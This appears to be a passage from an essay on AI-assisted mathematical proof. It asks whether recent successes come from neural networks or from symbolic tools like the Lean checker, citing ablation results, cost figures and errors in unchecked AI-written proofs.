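Exact checking can also expose some bad translations. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proving system that found several mistakes in a public collection of conjectures written in Lean. One entry, meant to state the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, lacked a condition, and the system proved it false as written. A bad translation that happened to be true would have passed this test. Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended, so someone still has to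 check that.

### Who is vindicated?

Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that language models had improved partly by writing and running code. A code interpreter applies exact rules to explicit symbols, so Marcus considered this a "neurosymbolic" approach, one that combines neural networks with symbolic methods. He had long recommended that combination, and in his view companies had adopted it without admitting it.

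The opposing view is that proof checkers and code interpreters are old and need little computing power, and that progress came from larger and better-trained networks. Lean dates from the 2010s, and computers could run programs long before expert systems existed. Adamczewski and Moalla et al. both interpret their results as support for Sutton's bitter lesson, though they criticise elaborate search procedures designed by people, not the use of Lean.

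Advocates of neural networks and of symbolic AI can both claim the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, ironically uses a dismissive name for language models. Yet few people would have trusted 17 million lines from a language model if Lean had not checked them. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, adds that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Not every recent result needed such guidance, since Claude found the core of its algorithm against the exponential time hypothesis without human input.

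A single success can't settle how much each part contributed. Experiments that change one part and keep the others fixed are better evidence.

### Changing one part at a time

Moalla and colleagues' system, h1, is a simple loop. A language model edits a Lean file, receives any errors after each edit, and submits it when it seems finished. If the validator rejects the file, a language model summarises what worked and what failed, and another round begins.

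| Kept the same | Changed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Loop and Lean | Claude Opus 4.7 → Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 13 of 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Lean | Hand-designed proof planning → simple loop | 597 → 598 of 672 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Lean | Rewriting whole proofs → small edits in h1's loop | 18 → 69 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, loop and Lean | Remove tools for searching the library and testing fragments | 69 → 49 of 100 |

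The first two rows support Marcus's opponents. A better network solved more problems with the same checker. A search plan designed by people added almost nothing, even though the hand-designed system in the second row had four attempts per problem to h1's one and cost about a third more than h1.

AlphaProof's own method has also lost its lead. It solved 50 of 100 research problems whose solutions were already known. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model with no special training for Lean, matched that in h1 for less than 30 cents a problem and solved 64 with a larger budget.

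The last two rows show that the connection between the network and the symbolic tools matters a great deal. Without library search and similar tools, h1 solved 20 fewer problems. Those tools give the network access to Mathlib, a knowledge base of definitions and proofs that people wrote in Lean over many years. The symbolic part takes little computing power to run, but it relies on those years of human work.

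Adamczewski's comparison is less controlled because the simpler system used a model released about three months after the one in AlphaProof Nexus. That system, a language model with a few basic tools, resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. Nexus had resolved 44, at a similar cost per success. Moalla and colleagues gave both of their systems the same model. On five open problems, the simpler system, h1, succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 76% for Nexus, and each success cost less than half as much. But they left out a sixth problem, which Nexus solved and h1 failed to solve in all sixteen attempts.

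### When simple heuristics replace the network

The network may not deserve most of the credit, because simpler methods have done as well in some areas. In olympiad geometry, a fast engine that used randomly chosen points instead of a neural network solved as many problems as the first AlphaGeometry. In symbolic regression, according to Otte and colleagues, transformers have only recently become competitive with genetic programming. Genetic programming starts with random formulas, changes and recombines them, and keeps those that fit the data best.

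In both fields the answers are short and a computer can test a candidate very quickly. A Lean proof, by contrast, can cite any of a huge number of theorems or introduce a new intermediate claim, so a program can't pick steps at random from a short list. One proof that h1 found ran to 7,124 lines. If each line had only two plausible versions, a random search would have to find one combination out of 2⁷¹²⁴. Feedback from Lean would cut this number enormously, but a program would still need good guesses about what to try, and for long proofs no known simple heuristic can replace the network in making them.

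### Where the money goes

Spending figures also favour Marcus's opponents. Moalla and colleagues calculate the cost of a proof from the text the language model reads and writes, excluding the cost of running Lean. On that measure, *Eureka* (2026) reports spending about 17 cents per problem on the same 672 university contest problems. Across its whole evaluation, 58% of the money went to successful runs, 15% to earlier attempts at problems it later solved, and 27% to problems it never solved.

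Lean can also take over some of the network's work. In *VERITAS* (2026), another Lean prover, turning off automatic proof procedures cut calls to Lean by 33% to 40% and raised language-model costs by 22% with one of its two models, but changed the number of theorems solved by at most two. Automation therefore saved money with that model but barely extended what the system could prove.

In Adamczewski's tests, each tenfold increase in the budget per conjecture led to about ten more resolved conjectures out of every hundred. Chess programs showed a similar pattern, but in these tests the extra money paid for more text from a neural network.

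### Without the checker

The most direct test is to remove exact checking altogether. *VERITAS* tested a milder change by hiding rejected attempts and Lean's error messages from the model that proposes proof steps. The system then solved four fewer theorems with one model and five fewer with another, out of about 200 solved in each case. Lean still checked the proofs, so this tested only the value of its feedback.

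Other systems have written proofs in ordinary language. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, an OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 of 42 points at the olympiad this way. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and nine mathematicians checked the argument. A network can therefore find a major result without using a formal checker.

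Exact checking helps less with producing ideas than with showing which ones are correct, and wrong proofs are harder to catch without it. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Shurui Liu reports that within days the company withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. He and his colleagues then ran their own reviewing program, which relies on language models, on eleven OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one.

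The symbolic part may contribute even more than this, because a model that writes in English could have learned from Lean's proof checks during training. Marcus (2026) objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that OpenAI disclosed neither its training methods nor whether the search used Lean. He writes that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where programs can check answers. A better test would be to train the same network with and without the results of Lean's checks, then compare the two versions on problems that Lean cannot check.
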